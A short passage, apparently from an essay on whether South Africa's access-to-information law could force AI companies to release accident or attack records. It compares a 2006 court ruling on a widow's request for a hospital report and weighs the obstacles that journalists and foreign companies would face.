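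A widow had less success when she sought an internal report on nursing standards from the private hospital where her husband had died. She wanted it to help her sue. In 2006 a majority of the same court refused her request because it thought she already knew enough to bring her claim. Her request is the closer parallel to one for an AI company's accident file, and the ruling suggests that a court will not order a record released just because it would be useful.

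Under a similar law elsewhere, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI for its logs of the attack, since it had a property interest to protect. A journalist with no personal stake would have a harder time naming a right to protect, and neither could ask about an accident that nobody outside the company knew of. Delay also hurts the requester, because a company that ignores a request counts as having refused it, and the requester must then complain or sue. None of the main frontier developers is based in South Africa, and a foreign company could dispute whether the act covers records it keeps in California.
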